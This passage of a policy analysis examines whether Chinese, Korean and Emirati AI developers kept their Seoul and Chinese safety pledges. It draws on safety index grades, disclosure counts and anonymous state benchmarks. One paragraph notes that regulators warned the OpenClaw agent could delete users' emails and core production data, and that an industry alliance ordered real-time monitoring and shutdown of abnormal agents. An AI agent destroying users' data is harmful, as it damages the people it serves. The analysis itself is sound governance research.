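| Grades, winter 2025 → summer 2026 | Zhipu (signed at Seoul) | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
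|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 4.3 | 1.12 → 0.88 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 1.02 → 0.47 |
| Risk assessment | D+ → F | D → F | D → F |
| Current harms | D → C- | D+ → C- | D+ → D- |
| Safety frameworks | D- → D- | F → D- | F → F |
| Existential safety | F → F | F → F | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F |
| Information sharing | C- → D | D+ → D | C- → D- |

In summer 2026 Zhipu did not get a higher letter grade than Alibaba in any of the six areas, and got a lower one for governance. Alibaba caught up with Zhipu on safety frameworks without signing the Seoul commitments or publishing a framework. The institute's reviewers wrote that all three companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation, not independent leadership on safety.

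The scoring should, if anything, favour Zhipu. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it answered the survey, and whether its staff endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zhipu did well on all three but got the same D as Alibaba. Reviewers called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, but they praised Alibaba for disclosing more than others about whether its models tend to misbehave.

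The changes over time are harder to interpret. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined, and the institute added two indicators, on incidents and military use. Reviewers chose their own weights and the institute averaged their grades, so part of the fall in scores may come from stricter reviewers. Comparing companies within one edition avoids this problem, but that comparison rests on three companies, and the 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

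The index has no grades for MiniMax or 01.AI, so it doesn't show whether they disclosed more than DeepSeek or Alibaba. The safety measures of autumn 2026 don't support the case for signing either, since most came from companies that had not signed at Seoul.

### Few releases with safety results

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on the findings.

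| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| A safety result that matched the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (part of the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result that the researchers could match to the model. Of the 31 matched results, 22 appeared only after launch, too late to help buyers decide whether to adopt the model on launch day.

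The 3.6% figure probably makes current practice look worse than it is. The count starts in 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first safety framework. It also averages about 95 releases per company, so it must include many minor versions for which few developers anywhere would publish separate tests. SemiAnalysis stopped counting before Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek published their results in October and November. The count covers only Chinese developers, so it does not show how US companies would do by the same measure.

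The figure also counts only what companies published. The Chinese industry commitments require companies to red-team each model before release, but a company could do that faithfully without publishing any numbers. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies may have tested in private, and DeepSeek reportedly did. The figure is therefore much better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how often companies broke the promise.

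Zhang and colleagues cite a smaller survey by Concordia AI, which found that three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Companies score better in this survey than in SemiAnalysis's because Concordia counts developers rather than releases, so a company that has published one result in five years counts fully instead of hardly at all.

### Test results without names

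Chinese developers also submit to tests by state-linked bodies, which publish only a small part of what they know. CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024, eight months before it announced the Chinese industry commitments. *Abandoned?*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, which translates Chinese writing on AI, checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still running, including SuperCLUE-Safety, which dates from September 2023.

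CAICT's safety evaluations were the "clear standout" for regular updates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, partly because CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance, which gets companies to take part. The 2026 round includes a measure of how autonomously AI systems write code, which is relevant to both loss of control and ordinary software safety.

CAICT usually leaves out model names when it publishes results. A buyer who knows only that its November 2025 report rated two of fifteen code-generating models high risk has no reason to prefer one company over another.

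When results are anonymous, the testers, and perhaps the ministry, still learn which model failed. This raises q, the chance that someone notices a lapse, for any penalty the government could impose, but q barely changes for customers, journalists and foreign governments. Companies can still advertise good scores and stay silent about bad ones. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and it may improve their models. But a Chinese signatory could be keeping much of its promise without getting credit abroad. The new state-led benchmark that Chen described would make adherence much easier to check if its operators named the models.

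### The 17 signers of the Chinese commitments

The SemiAnalysis count gives one total for almost six years, so it cannot show whether companies changed after they signed the Chinese pledge in December 2024. But at most 31 releases since then can have come with a matching result, even if there were none before.

Seven of the nine companies in the count signed the pledge, and Moonshot and StepFun did not. Five of the nine took safety measures between August and November 2026. Four of them, Zhipu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed, and the fifth, Moonshot, took the most costly measure. Signatories made up 80% of the companies that took measures and 78% of all nine, which is about what one would expect if signing had no effect.

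The dates are also weak evidence that the pledge had much influence. The measures came at least 20 months after the first signing and more than a year after the July 2025 revision. DeepSeek's private tests are the best candidate for an early effect, because the South China Morning Post reported on them in 2025, when the pledge was less than a year old. But DeepSeek may just as well have run such tests before the pledge.

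The pledge may have helped in ways that don't show up in model releases. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators restricted its use in state bodies and warned that it could delete users' emails and core production data. The AI Industry Alliance then told organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut down any that behaved abnormally. The alliance can instruct its members within weeks and could do the same for severe risks, but so far it has acted on a risk that regulators had already taken up.

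### Scoring the five explanations

Each of the five explanations for signing predicted which promises a company would keep. The table compares those predictions with the record.

| Explanation | Prediction | Supporting evidence | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promises cost little | Companies keep only the easy ones | Almost no public sign of testing or restraint at six of the seven | Five had not published a framework, which seemed easy |
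| Legitimacy and market access | Companies keep the visible ones | Naver and G42 published frameworks; Zhipu answers foreign surveys | Samsung, Zhipu and MiniMax had foreign customers or investors and published none |
| The home government's diplomacy | Companies keep those the government cites or checks | Zhipu defers to its regulator; the Chinese signatories neglected the foreign text | Samsung and a state-owned Emirati institute published nothing |
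| A condition for chips or partnerships | Companies keep those the supplier checks | G42 protected its American chips | G42 published a framework that no known chip condition required |
| Fear of the risks | Companies take the measures that reduce risk most, seen or unseen | Zhipu's delay and its chief executive's warnings | Zhipu commissioned no outside tests; little is public about the others |

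The missing frameworks are the most informative result. Since q is close to 1 for this promise, a company that breaks it reveals that

**L + V ≤ K**

which means that the loss from its failure, plus whatever value it puts on having a framework, is no greater than the cost of writing one. The imaginary unwatched company in the earlier example would have published, since it stood to lose 36 and the framework cost it 1. Five real companies did not, so the example must have been wrong about L or K.

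L was probably too high. The institute's index, AI Frontiers and a conference paper have all named Zhipu as a company that missed the promise, yet its market value soared. K may also have been too low. Drafting a framework costs companies like Samsung a trivial amount, but publishing one gives critics a standard to hold the company to at the next release. An open-weight developer would have to state in advance when it would stop giving models away. A Chinese company might hesitate to publish red lines on biological weapons before its own regulator had done so. These possible drawbacks would explain why publishing a framework was harder than keeping some other promises, even though it was the easiest to check.

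This weakens the low-cost and legitimacy explanations most. It is still plausible that signing required little of companies, but the low-cost explanation's prediction about adherence needs correcting because the framework was one of the more demanding promises. The legitimacy explanation is weakened further, since it implied that companies would publish what foreigners can see, and most did not.

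### Company by company

**G42** fits the partnership explanation best, if that explanation covers Washington's goodwill as well as written terms. It published a framework that is thorough on paper while US officials were deciding how much to trust the company. A strict version, limited to written terms, fails because no known term of G42's deal with Microsoft required a framework. The cheap talk explanation also fits badly. It is unknown whether G42 applies the framework.

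Naver fits both the diplomatic and legitimacy explanations, and nothing in the record shows which is the better one. The South Korean government co-hosted the summit, and Naver can show its published framework to customers. Access to chips explains little, and because the framework has no capability thresholds, it is little evidence that Naver acted out of fear.

Samsung counts against both explanations that fit Naver. It is under the same government, signed at the same summit, and sells to far more foreigners, yet it had published nothing by December 2025. The explanation that fits Samsung best is that signing required little. Its managers may also have concluded that a pledge on frontier AI did not apply to the models on their phones, so they had no promise to keep.

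The state-owned Technology Innovation Institute was not among the most reliable signatories, though it should have been if a government's wishes decide adherence. Signing required little, which explains its signature about as well as anything, and its practice of releasing its model weights for free may explain why it has no safety framework.

The search for legitimacy plausibly explains why MiniMax signed in the year before its Hong Kong listing, but it doesn't explain why the company still had no framework in December 2025. That was only weeks before the listing, when such a document would have been most useful for reassuring foreign investors.

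Almost nothing is known about 01.AI except that it signed the commitments and has not published a framework. It may have signed because signing required little of it, but the record fits any explanation that allows for a company not following through. The explanation that it signed out of fear of the risks has the least support.

Zhipu's decision to sign and its later conduct need separate explanations. A desire for legitimacy could explain why it signed, because few foreigners had heard of the company in 2024. Since then it has deferred to Chinese regulators. The institute's reviewers called its reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Access to chips doesn't explain Zhipu's behavior, or that of any other Chinese signatory.

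Zhipu also has the strongest evidence of concern among the seven. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The institute found no other corporate leaders from the nine companies in its index among the signatories, although 15 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Signing took some courage, since Zhipu says it wants to build very advanced AI itself. But the letter is another signed statement, and Zhipu did not fully keep the last commitment it signed. The August delay is better evidence, though it involved only one release.

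### Why the record does not settle it

With seven companies and five explanations, almost any pattern can be made to fit. The two most useful comparisons, Naver with Samsung and G42 with the Technology Innovation Institute, are between companies under the same government, but the companies differ in many other ways. Another explanation could therefore account for either contrast, and a new framework from Samsung would change the South Korean result.

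Motives also add up, so a company that cares a lot about safety may keep a promise even if the penalty for breaking it is small, while one that doesn't care may keep the same promise because the penalty is large. G42's managers may have wanted chips, respect in Washington and safer models all at once, and their framework would look the same whichever mattered most.

Companies also choose whether to sign. If those that signed were already more careful, Zhipu's higher score in the winter 2025 index overstates the effect of signing. If less careful companies were more likely to sign, as dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the score understates it. Grades from before May 2024 would help distinguish these possibilities, but the index had not yet started. A change in Zhipu's conduct just after it signed would also help, but none is visible.

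Unpublished testing could prove parts of the table wrong. DeepSeek's private evaluations became public only because someone told a reporter, and there may be similar work at MiniMax, Samsung or any of the other companies. Such work would improve their record on testing but not their record on publishing, and it would strengthen the case for fear as a motive. Outsiders are therefore more likely to underestimate what these companies do than to overestimate it, except where they rely on the companies' own answers.

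Language adds a smaller error of the same kind. The signatories work in Korean, Chinese and Arabic as well as English, and an English-speaking researcher could miss a policy on a Chinese company's website or in a filing to a regulator. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document with that word in its title might cover biological weapons or only customer data. But language probably does not explain the main result. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Siddiqui and colleagues read more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in the original languages. The study found that US labs define dangerous capabilities and test for them in their safety frameworks, while Chinese labs acknowledge the practice but had not yet systematically adopted it.
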